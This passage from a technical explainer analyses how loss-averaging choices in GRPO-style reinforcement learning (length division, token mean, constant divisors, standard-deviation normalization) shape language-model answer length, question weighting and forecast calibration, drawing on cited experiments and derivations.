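Dr. GRPO removes both the length division and the division by standard deviation, so comparing it with GRPO can't alone show which change kept the answers short. The length division is the more likely cause of a difference between short and long answers to the same question, because the standard deviation scales all answers to a question equally. But removing the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, and answers may become shorter if hard questions count for less.

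*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests the changes one at a time, training a model of about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version divided by a constant instead of by answer length, and another, Dr. GRPO, also dropped the division by the standard deviation. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 percent with two random seeds, against 52.6 percent for a single run of standard GRPO. It was the only variant to beat the standard run with both seeds, but its average lead was smaller than the difference between its seeds. These accuracy scores also don't show whether answer length changed, since a variant can alter length without affecting accuracy.

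GSPO, the variant that computes one probability ratio per response, allows a cleaner test of the division. Its ratio is a geometric mean over the response's tokens, so the division by length happens inside the ratio instead of in front of the sum. Liu, Yin and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan made a version that multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division and changes nothing else. With this change, answers grew longer during training, whereas they had been getting shorter under GSPO.

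In this case, the division made answers shorter. The researchers think this happened because GSPO's clip discards more tokens from wrong answers than from right ones, so right answers dominate the update, and among right answers the division favours shorter ones. When they trained the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with GRPO and with GSPO under otherwise identical conditions, its answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

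The Meituan team is less worried about plain GRPO. They write that right and wrong answers contribute roughly equally to each update, so the length bias is "not very significant". This agrees with the cancellation in the example of eight answers.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found a small effect in *R²PO*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with GRPO and compared the model after 100 steps with a late version. Right answers averaged 212 tokens in both, while wrong answers grew by 5 percent, from 281 tokens to 295. The direction fits the theory, but the averages come from only 100 test questions. If the model was about as accurate on those as on the full test, where it got 81 percent right, the late average for wrong answers comes from roughly 20 answers, and a few unusually long ones could account for the increase.

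Fatemi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that one can't infer a preference for length from the divisor alone, because a longer response also has more terms in the sum. They are right about the value of the loss. Before the first update, all the probability ratios are 1, so the average over a response's tokens is the same for 100 tokens as for 400. But the update depends on the gradient, and there the division does reduce the weight on a long response, as the formula for its contribution shows. Their own result for right answers contains the ratio of the short answer's length to the long one's, which comes from the same division.

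Stop tokens may also contribute to longer wrong answers. Every finished response ends with a stop token, and a negative advantage makes that token less likely at that point, so the model tends to keep writing. Because this would happen with or without the length division, it can't explain why GRPO's wrong answers were longer than Dr. GRPO's, but it might explain some of the growth that remains under Dr. GRPO. The length division also makes the penalty on stopping stronger for shorter wrong answers. In the four-answer example, it is four times as strong after a 100-token wrong answer as after a 400-token one.

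*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that learning from wrong answers lengthens responses even without the division. Mu, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, using both standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO. They then tested each version on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with a generous length limit and with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The drop in accuracy under the tighter limit roughly indicates how much a version depended on long answers.

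| Training | Accuracy, generous limit (%) | Points lost at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wrong answers only | 34.95 | 5.26 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 34.01 | 3.75 |
| Dr. GRPO, wrong answers only | 33.18 | 4.90 |
| Dr. GRPO, right answers only | 33.65 | 3.70 |

The model that learned from wrong answers lost more accuracy than the one that learned from right answers, by 1.5 points with GRPO and 1.2 with Dr. GRPO. If lost accuracy is a fair stand-in for length, removing the divisions eliminated only a small part of the tendency toward longer wrong answers. The differences are small for a test of 30 problems, even averaged over 64 attempts at each, although a second competition showed a similar pattern.

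Samineni and colleagues measured answer length while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Under GRPO, the average length of wrong answers fell at first and then rose substantially, while right answers lengthened only slightly. The researchers also tried a simpler method that raises the probability of right answers, lowers that of wrong ones and gives both a fixed weight. Wrong answers grew longer under this method too, but not when the researchers trained the model on right answers only.

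They attribute the growth to spreading one advantage evenly over all the tokens and scaling it by length. Their experiment shows only that the growth depends on training with wrong answers. Leaving those answers out removes both the effect of the length division on them and the penalty on their stop tokens, so the experiment doesn't separate the two. The model trained only on right answers also solved fewer puzzles, 54 percent against 71 percent for GRPO, so the two models' wrong answers came from different sets of puzzles.

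Question difficulty affects most comparisons of right and wrong answers. Hard questions need more working, and a model gets more of them wrong, so its wrong answers will tend to be longer even if the training code has no bias. Fatemi and colleagues found this pattern in models with very different training. On 500 MATH problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens when right and 1,107 when wrong, while a small reasoning model trained to imitate R1 averaged 3,518 and 11,519.

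R1-Zero shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Liu and colleagues compared it with the pretrained model DeepSeek started from on 500 MATH questions, excluding answers that the token limit had cut off.

| Average length in characters | Before reinforcement learning | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

After training, wrong answers were longer than right ones, as the theory predicts, but they had been longer by nearly the same ratio before training. Both kinds grew about eightfold. The length division alone should have shortened the right answers, so something else must have made them grow. The division could still have contributed to the growth of the wrong ones. R1-Zero could solve many harder questions that the earlier model had failed, and its answers to these may have raised the average length of right answers, hiding a widening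 gap between right and wrong ones.

The difficulty of training questions can also change answer length. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, sorted geometry problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then used GRPO to train one copy of the model on the easy problems and another on the hard ones. The copy trained on hard problems gave much longer answers, with little gain in accuracy, while the copy trained on easy ones became more accurate and gave shorter answers. The researchers attribute this to dividing by answer length, since hard problems produce more wrong answers. But both copies were trained with that division, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Hard problems may also teach a model to write more because longer working helps to solve them.

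Liu, Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect of data under GSPO. With the same code in both runs, a model's answers got shorter when they trained it on one collection of problems, and got longer when they added a second collection that required more complex reasoning.

Longer answers can also be useful, so length is a poor measure of the harm the division does. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota trained many versions of three models with different controls on length in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best version with a length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7 percent right. A version with no penalty averaged more than 12,000 tokens and got 19.5 percent.

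However, when the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the most common one was correct more often as length increased, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. But longer reasoning scattered more of the individual answers away from the correct one, and a user who asks a question once gets only one of these answers.

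## Other ways to average the loss and their effects on length

A developer who stops dividing the loss by each response's length has to divide it by something else, and the replacement affects response length in its own way. GRPO takes a mean per response, DAPO takes a mean over all the tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant.

### One pair of answers under three rules

Let $\ell_i$ be the sum of the losses on the tokens of response $i$, $T_i$ the length of that response and $G$ the number of responses in the group. Let $C$ be a constant that the developer sets before training, such as the maximum length. The three losses are

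$$L_{\text{response}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{\ell_i}{T_i}$$

$$L_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\sum_i T_i}\qquad\quad L_{\text{constant}}=\frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{G\,C}$$

Suppose a group contains one right answer of 100 tokens, with an advantage of +1, and one wrong answer of 300 tokens, with an advantage of −1. The constant is 3,000.

| Rule | Weight on each token of the right answer | Weight on each token of the wrong answer | Split of the total weight, right to wrong |
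|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per response | +0.005 | −0.0017 | 1/2 to 1/2 |
| Mean over all tokens | +0.0025 | −0.0025 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Fixed constant | +0.00017 | −0.00017 | 1/4 to 3/4 |

The token mean and the constant treat this pair alike, but they can differ across questions. If the answers to an easy question total 4,000 tokens and those to a hard question total 40,000, a token mean within each group gives each token in the hard question's answers a tenth of the weight of a token in the easy question's answers. The constant gives every token the same weight. Some programs take the token mean over the whole batch, which also weights all its tokens equally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives code for this version. It describes two runs that differ only in the averaging line, one drifting toward concise answers and the other toward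 rambling ones.

The shares in the table overstate the long answer's influence because the gradients of an answer's tokens point in different directions and partly cancel. If these gradients are similar in size and the answer comes from the current policy, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the answer's length. The sum for the 300-token answer is then typically about 1.7 times as large as the sum for the 100-token answer, rather than three times.

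### Arguments for and against the token mean

The case for the token mean came from training on long reasoning. *DAPO* (2025) reports that under the per-response mean, Qwen2.5-32B learned too little from good long answers because each of their tokens counted for so little. The per-response mean also barely penalized the gibberish and repeated words that very long answers often contained. Length and entropy rose in a way the team considered unhealthy. Switching to the token mean raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41 to 42 percent, but the team found training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

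*Learning When to Think* (2026) used the token mean to train a model that can answer in a brief mode or a long one. The long mode handles the hardest problems, and averaging per response would have given its tokens the weakest gradients.

The mean per response can also affect how thorough a model is. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. A good answer that finds about 500 objects can run to more than 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Early in training, shorter answers are more likely to have a positive advantage, and dividing by length strengthens the update toward them. According to the team's analysis, the model therefore learns to report fewer objects. A user would probably see this as carelessness.

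The token mean gives too much weight to a few answers when they are far longer than the rest. *EviRover* (2026) makes this argument about agents, which may take many steps to finish a task. Suppose a group has seven answers of 500 tokens and one of 10,000. The longest holds 74 percent of the token weight. The effective number of answers, by the standard measure of one divided by the sum of the squared shares, is 1.8 instead of eight. Dividing by a fixed constant gives each answer the same share within a group as the token mean does, so it has the same weakness.

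### Sign-length coupling and Balanced Aggregation

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, give names to the biases on each side. The mean per response has a "sequence equal-weighting bias": every response counts equally, so each token of a long response counts for less. The token mean has "sign-length coupling", in which the balance between encouraging right answers and discouraging wrong ones depends on their lengths. With a 1-or-0 reward, and leaving out factors common to both sides, the two objectives become

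$$J_{\text{token}}\propto \bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\qquad\qquad J_{\text{response}}\propto \bar\delta_+-\bar\delta_-$$

Here $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of right and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the averages of the clipped probability ratio over the tokens in each group. The token mean averages over all the tokens in a group at once, while the mean per response averages within each answer first. If wrong answers are three times as long as right ones, the token mean gives them three times the weight.

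This coupling doesn't mean that the token mean favours long answers. With advantages that average zero, it lengthens answers only if right answers are already longer than wrong ones. The Price equation shows why. If an update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the average length $\bar T$ changes by

$$\Delta \bar T=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat A,T)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. For the pair of answers above, the covariance is (100 − 300)/2 = −100, so the model's answers get shorter. The long answer has most of the weight, but the weight pushes its probability down. A right answer of 100 tokens and a right answer of 400 both gain by the same factor, so this rule has no preference between them. The mean per response, by contrast, favours the shorter one.

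Huang and colleagues' remedy, Balanced Aggregation, averages the loss over all tokens in the right answers, does the same for the wrong answers, and combines the two averages in proportion to the number of answers on each side. For the pair above, this gives the same weights as the mean per response, but the two methods can differ in larger groups. Suppose the right answers have 100 and 300 tokens and the wrong ones have 200 and 1,000. Balanced Aggregation gives every token in the right answers a weight of +0.00125, whereas the mean per response gives +0.0025 to each token in the shorter right answer and +0.0008 to each token in the longer one. Under Balanced Aggregation, each token in the wrong answers gets −0.0004.

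Some length bias remains, because a long wrong answer increases the divisor for wrong answers, which reduces its own penalty per token. If it is the only wrong answer in the group, the reduction is as large as under the mean per response. A model that gets most of its training questions right will produce many such groups.

The team trained two models on each of two sets of math problems, changing only the averaging rule. The scores below are average accuracies over six math and coding tests after 500 training steps.

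| Model and training set | Mean per response (%) | Token mean (%) | Balanced Aggregation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation ranked first in three of the four cases. It led by 2.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k and by at most 0.3 points in the other two. The team doesn't report how much results varied across random seeds, so the smaller leads may be due to chance.

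Huang and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing between the two older methods. The token mean should do better when lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths, and the mean per response should do better in the opposite case. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit the first case and Qwen3-1.7B the second. The scores only partly match this rule. The token mean had higher peak accuracy than the mean per response in three of the four comparisons, including one with Qwen3-1.7B, but lower final accuracy in three of the four, including one with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The clearer result is that runs with the token mean lost more of their gains late in training.

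The loss also drifted well above zero under the token mean, while it stayed close to zero under the other two rules. The researchers take this as evidence of the coupling. It does confirm that wrong answers were longer, as in the pair of answers above, which has a loss of +0.5 under the token mean and 0 under the mean per response. But a positive loss does no harm by itself, since the update depends on the gradient.

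### Why GSPO's answers got shorter

Clipping can turn a mild length bias into a strong one. When Liu, Yin and colleagues changed only the loss, a vision-language model's answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, although both losses divide by length. They attribute this to the combination of that division and the way GSPO clips.

GSPO's averaged ratio for a whole response is

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

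Averaging keeps this ratio close to 1, so GSPO needs narrow limits, which the Meituan team set at 0.998 and 1.0025. When a response's ratio passes its limit, GSPO drops all of the response's tokens from the update. GRPO drops only the individual tokens whose own ratios pass their limit, and in practice it drops a much smaller share of tokens.

The limits also leave less room for wrong answers than for right ones. Training pushes a wrong answer's ratio down, and the answer drops out of the update once its ratio falls by more than 0.002, to below 0.998. A right answer's ratio can rise by 0.0025 before the answer drops out. The team says that more wrong answers than right ones therefore hit their limit, so right answers dominate the update.

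Suppose a group has four right answers and four wrong ones, and each set of four has two answers of 100 tokens and two of 400. Dividing by length gives each short answer a weight of 0.01 and each long one 0.0025, positive if right and negative if wrong. Without clipping, the weights cancel at both lengths. If the clip removes one short and one long wrong answer, the remaining weights add up to +0.01 for short answers and +0.0025 for long ones. Short answers then become more common in the next batch at the expense of long ones, and the process repeats.

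The team's correction, which multiplies each response's loss by its length, is called Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO). Leaving out the clip, it changes a response's contribution to the update as follows:

$$\underbrace{s_i\,\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}_{\text{GSPO}}\;\longrightarrow\;\underbrace{s_i\,\hat A_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}_{\text{LUSPO}}$$

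In the example, every answer now has a weight of +1 or −1. After the clip removes the same two wrong answers, the weights add up to +1 for short answers and +1 for long ones, so the update favors neither length.

LUSPO produced longer and more accurate answers than GSPO in both text models that the team tried.

| Model | Loss | Average length, in tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
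| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The vision-language model averaged 45.6 percent over six tests when trained with LUSPO, 44.0 with GRPO and 43.6 with GSPO. LUSPO did worse than GRPO on two of the tests, and most of its lead over GRPO came from a single test of visual logic. Preventing the collapse in length does not fully explain the gain over GSPO, because LUSPO still led by 45.9 to 43.6 when the team added a second training set, on which GSPO's answers grew instead of shrinking.

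These results don't test whether uneven clipping makes the division so powerful. A GSPO run with equal upper and lower clipping limits would test this, because right and wrong answers could then move equally far before being clipped.

Length also affects GSPO through the exponent in its ratio, which LUSPO doesn't change. *ReSPO* (2026) explains that two responses with the same average change per token get the same ratio, even if their total probabilities have changed by different amounts. For example, if the logarithm of each token's probability has risen by 0.001, a 100-token response has become about 1.1 times as likely and a 1,000-token response about 2.7 times as likely, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.001. The strength of GSPO's correction for slightly out-of-date samples therefore depends on length.

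### Whether any rule can be neutral

People disagree about these rules partly because they use "neutral" in two ways. It can mean that a rule is unbiased, so its average update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, or that it is length-invariant, so a long answer has no more influence on the update than a short one.

In *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the choice of whether to divide by length as a dilemma. If a right answer has 50 tokens and a wrong one has 500, dividing by length gives each token of the short answer ten times the weight. Without the division, the long answer's 500 terms add up to a much larger effect on the update. They see no correct middle ground, and they object to both Dr. GRPO and LUSPO because long answers keep their larger effect.

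In July 2026, six of the same researchers stated the dilemma as a theorem in a preprint, *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. The theorem says that when the reward depends only on the finished answer, no weighting by length can be both unbiased and length-invariant. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, notes that this result relies on explicit realizability assumptions, which concern the probabilities the model can produce. Such a theorem needs them because the conflict can arise only if a model can move probability between short and long answers.

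No weighting based on length can both be unbiased and give responses of different lengths the same total weight. Suppose the code multiplies every token's loss in a response of length $T$ by a weight $w(T)$, and two correct answers of different lengths earn the same reward. Because the rewards are equal, an unbiased rule must give their tokens the same weight, so $w$ must be the same for both answers. But the total weight on a response's tokens is $T\,w(T)$, which is equal for both only if $w$ is proportional to $1/T$.

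Dividing by length also breaks the reasoning that makes a baseline harmless. In Schwab's analysis, with reward $R$, a fixed baseline $b$ and $S$ for the gradient of a response's log-probability, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}(R-b)\,S\right]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{T}\right]-b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]$$

The first term favours short correct answers. The second term, which would be zero without the division, lowers the average of $1/T$ and so favours longer answers. This effect grows as the baseline rises, so a change meant only to reduce noise also affects length.

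Schwab's paper comes closest to answering the theorem. Schwab does not dispute the conflict but points out that a biased update may still raise the reward. If all right answers have one length and all wrong answers another, dividing by length still improves the success rate, provided the steps are small. It can do harm only if lengths vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones.

Schwab gives an exact case. A policy has three possible answers:

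| Answer | Probability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.1 | 100 |
| Right and short | 0.1 | 1 |
| Right and long | 0.8 | 100 |

Dividing by length gives the short right answer 100 times the weight of the long one. The short answer gains probability so fast that the others lose probability, and the long right answer loses the most because the policy samples it so often. The wrong answer gains some of that lost probability, so the failure rate rises. For this policy, that happens only if the other answers are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 sets of probabilities. The update never raised the failure rate at a length ratio of 10, but it did for 13 percent of the sets at a ratio of 100.

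In a second constructed system, a small decision process with nine possible paths, the biased rule, which divides by length, did worse at first and better later. The expected reward started at 0.855. After 512 samples, the unbiased rule had raised it by 0.021, while dividing by length had lowered it by 0.004. After 8,192 samples, the unbiased rule reached 0.955 and dividing by length reached 0.971. Dividing by length finished ahead at all three step sizes that Schwab tried. This is a toy system with a baseline shared across prompts and one response per prompt, not GRPO training of a language model, but it shows that an unbiased rule does not always learn faster over a whole run.

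Ding and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by making the answers equal in length. In their method, EqLen, the model writes two answers side by side. When one ends, the code cuts the other at the same length and compares the two pieces. It then starts two new continuations from the unfinished piece and repeats the process. Since the pieces in each pair have the same length, dividing by length can't favour either. On AIME 2025, EqLen beat the strongest method they compared it with by 5.4 points.

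EqLen changes more than the weighting, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. An unfinished piece has no final answer to check, so the code gives it the highest reward any of its continuations earns. EqLen therefore changes both the scores and the samples, and either change could explain the gain in accuracy. The pairs also differ in length, and the code still divides by length within each pair, so tokens in shorter pairs count for more.

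A developer who wants no preference between equally good answers of different lengths can divide the loss by a fixed constant, as long as the clip has no effect and the code does not also divide by the standard deviation. The token mean is nearly neutral. In a group of 16 answers where the other 15 average 1,000 tokens, a right answer of 2,000 tokens gets about 9 percent less weight per token than one of 500 would have got. Under the mean per response, it would get 75 percent less. However, a neutral rule lets a few long answers dominate an update, which can make training less stable, and no choice of divisor prevents this without bringing back a bias.

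An averaging method with no built-in length preference can still produce responses of the wrong length. Nohara and colleagues trained models using the token mean, with and without a length penalty that was stronger for easier questions. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base overshot the best length, but Qwen3-1.7B did as well as it did with the best penalty, or slightly better. A third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was most accurate at an intermediate length on all four mathematics tests, and its accuracy on coding tests peaked in a similar way.

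The best length therefore depends on the model and on how the developer will use the answers. A system that takes a vote among many sampled answers can make use of longer reasoning than one that shows users a single answer. A developer who wants longer or shorter answers can add a length penalty to the reward and tune it. An audit of the reward scores can find this penalty, but not a length preference that comes from the divisor.

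## Dividing by the spread of rewards, and overconfidence

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which changes how much each question counts in training. When a model learns to forecast chance events, this division pushes its stated probabilities toward 0 or 100 percent, even if the reward is highest for accurate probabilities.

### Extra weight for very easy and very hard questions

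With a 1-or-0 reward, a group's standard deviation depends only on how many answers are right. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, it is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

This is largest for an even split and zero when every answer gets the same mark. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how dividing by it affects the update for one question. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers, and $\bar s_-$ the same average over the wrong ones. Leaving out the length division, the clip and the KL penalty, the update is

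$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)}_{\text{without the division}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)}_{\text{with the division}}$$

Dividing by the spread of rewards changes the size of the update for a question but not its direction, which is from wrong answers toward right ones. For example, one group of eight answers might have four right and another only one. If the average gradients for right and wrong answers differ by the same amount in both groups, the evenly split group produces an update 2.3 times as large without the division, but only 1.5 times as large with it. The division therefore gives very easy and very hard questions a larger share of the training.

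Liu and colleagues named this the "question-level difficulty bias". They note that advantages are often normalized in reinforcement learning, but usually over a whole batch, which scales all questions alike.

In large groups, a question with success rate $p$ gets an extra weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 for a question the model solves half the time, and about 4.6 for one it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. Training then raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate. Improving from 1 to 2 percent on one question therefore counts about four times as much as improving from 50 to 51 percent on another.

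To see how much this matters on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which other researchers had recorded how often a Llama model succeeded in 64 attempts. They looked at the problems the model solved less than 10 or more than 90 percent of the time. With very large groups, the division would raise these problems' share of the total update from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. With groups of eight, a more common size, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because the answers in a small group on such problems are often all correct or all wrong, and the group then contributes nothing.

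The extra weight can be useful. In a simulated run where each of 6,000 problems had a single adjustable success rate, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. The simulation treated the problems as independent, but in a real model they share parameters, so progress on one can help or hurt another.

AdamW already does most of what the division is usually meant to do, which is to remove the scale of the rewards. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying every reward by the same factor leaves AdamW's updates practically unchanged when there is no KL penalty. In such runs, the division mainly changes how much weight each question gets relative to the others. Among the methods the paper compares, DAPO and GSPO keep the division, while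 Dr. GRPO and the version of GRPO that DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model drop it.

The division also doesn't correct other errors related to difficulty. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the group average overstates the success rate on hard questions once groups with all right or all wrong answers are excluded. Suppose a model solves a question 5 percent of the time and answers it eight times. Among the remaining groups, the average success rate is about 15 percent, so a right answer looks less unusual than it is. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this error but does not remove it.

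When a reward model scores the replies instead of a checker, the small score differences that the division magnifies, as in the goblin example, may be mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division in this setting made a model's replies more varied and improved their quality on two tests of general chat. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

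### Training a model to forecast chance events

Dividing by the spread of rewards changes only the size of the update when a question has a fixed answer, but it can change which forecast the model learns to give when the outcome depends on chance. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by training models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event.

Their reward was the log-likelihood of what happened. For a forecast $\hat p$ and an outcome $a$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the reward is

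$$r(\hat p,a)=a\log\hat p+(1-a)\log(1-\hat p)$$

This is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the highest average score by stating the true probability. If an event happens 70 percent of the time, a forecast of 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, 0.9 earns −0.76 and 0.99 earns −1.39. A model that learned to maximize this reward would not exaggerate its confidence.

The first experiment used synthetic data, so the researchers knew the true probabilities. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category a random rate of "yes" answers, and drew each question's answer at that rate. Their "language model" was a table of adjustable probabilities, which held each category's chance of getting each of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it with GRPO, GRPO without the division, PPO, and RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others and doesn't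 divide by the standard deviation.

In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, predicted the results of a biology experiment. The experimenters had used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to lower the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. The model estimated the probability, from 1 to 99 percent, that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in the cell. The prompt described this pattern using 15 marker genes. The effect was strong in half the cases in the data. The test used suppressed genes that had not appeared in training.

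Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and compared each bin's average forecast with how often the events in it happened:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of forecasts, $\bar p_b$ is the bin's average forecast, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of its events that happened. A score of zero is perfect. Accuracy, by contrast, counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50 percent.

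| Method | ECE, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the synthetic data, the model trained with GRPO learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. These extreme forecasts account for the whole error, since the model was 99 percent confident but right 75.1 percent of the time, a gap of 0.239.

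A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault, because 0.7 and 0.99 are both above 50 percent. The fault did show up in how well the model ranked events, because a model that forecasts only 0.01 or 0.99 can't separate likely events from nearly certain ones. On the synthetic data, the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't was 0.75 with the division and 0.82 without it. On CRISPR, it was 0.69 with the division and 0.72 without it.

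The researchers also tested whether clipping caused the error. On the synthetic data, they made ten updates from each batch, first with the usual clip limit of 0.2 and then with 0.001, which clips very often. GRPO's error was 0.239 with both limits. Without dividing by the spread of rewards, it was 0.005 with both. The length division can't explain the CRISPR result either, because the researchers had switched it off for all four methods.

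The researchers tested all four CRISPR models at the same point in training, which was the best point for the three well-calibrated ones. GRPO's reward on validation data had begun to fall long before then, but they kept training it to see where its forecasts would end up. A developer watching that reward might have stopped earlier, with a less overconfident model. The 0.292 therefore shows how overconfident the division can make a model, but a model released by a careful team would not necessarily be that overconfident.

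Both experiments used the log-likelihood reward for numerical forecasts of chance events. One used a table of numbers and the other a small model.

### Why the forecasts run to the extremes

The explanation depends on every forecast in a group facing the same outcome. Either the event happened, and all the forecasts get scores for "yes", or it didn't, and all get scores for "no". The scores usually have a different spread in each case, so the code divides by a different number depending on what happened. For an event with true probability $p$, Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a forecast $\hat p$ in a large group is roughly

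$$p\,\frac{r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the average and spread of the scores when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same quantities when it doesn't. The formula omits the small constant that the code adds to each spread to avoid dividing by zero.

A local approximation shows where this leads. Suppose the forecasts cluster near a value $q$ with a small spread $s$, and consider one that is $d$ above the average. If the event happens, its score is about $d/q$ better than average, and the scores have a spread of about $s/q$. If the event doesn't happen, its score is about $d/(1-q)$ worse than average, and the spread is about $s/(1-q)$. The average push on this forecast is then

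$$\underbrace{d\left(\frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)}_{\text{without the division}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\frac{p\,d}{s}-\frac{(1-p)\,d}{s}=\frac{(2p-1)\,d}{s}}_{\text{with the division}}$$

Without the division, the push is upward when the forecasts are too low, downward when they are too high, and zero when $q=p$, so the forecasts settle at the true probability. With the division, the push doesn't depend on $q$. If $p$ is 0.7, the push is always $0.4\,d/s$ towards higher forecasts, so they rise to the highest value available. If $p$ is below one half, they fall to the lowest.

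The log-likelihood reward normally prevents overconfidence because the penalty for a wrong forecast grows with confidence. Raising a forecast from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 0.011 to the reward if the event happens and subtracts about 0.105 if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread of rewards makes the gain and the loss about the same size, so training always pushes the forecast toward the more likely outcome.

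The approximation requires large groups and a cluster that is narrow compared with its distance from 0 and 1, but a group of two shows the same effect without approximation. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the two forecasts are 0.7 and 0.8. With the division, the higher-scoring forecast gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the margin. The forecast of 0.8 scores higher 70 percent of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.014, and training correctly favours 0.7.

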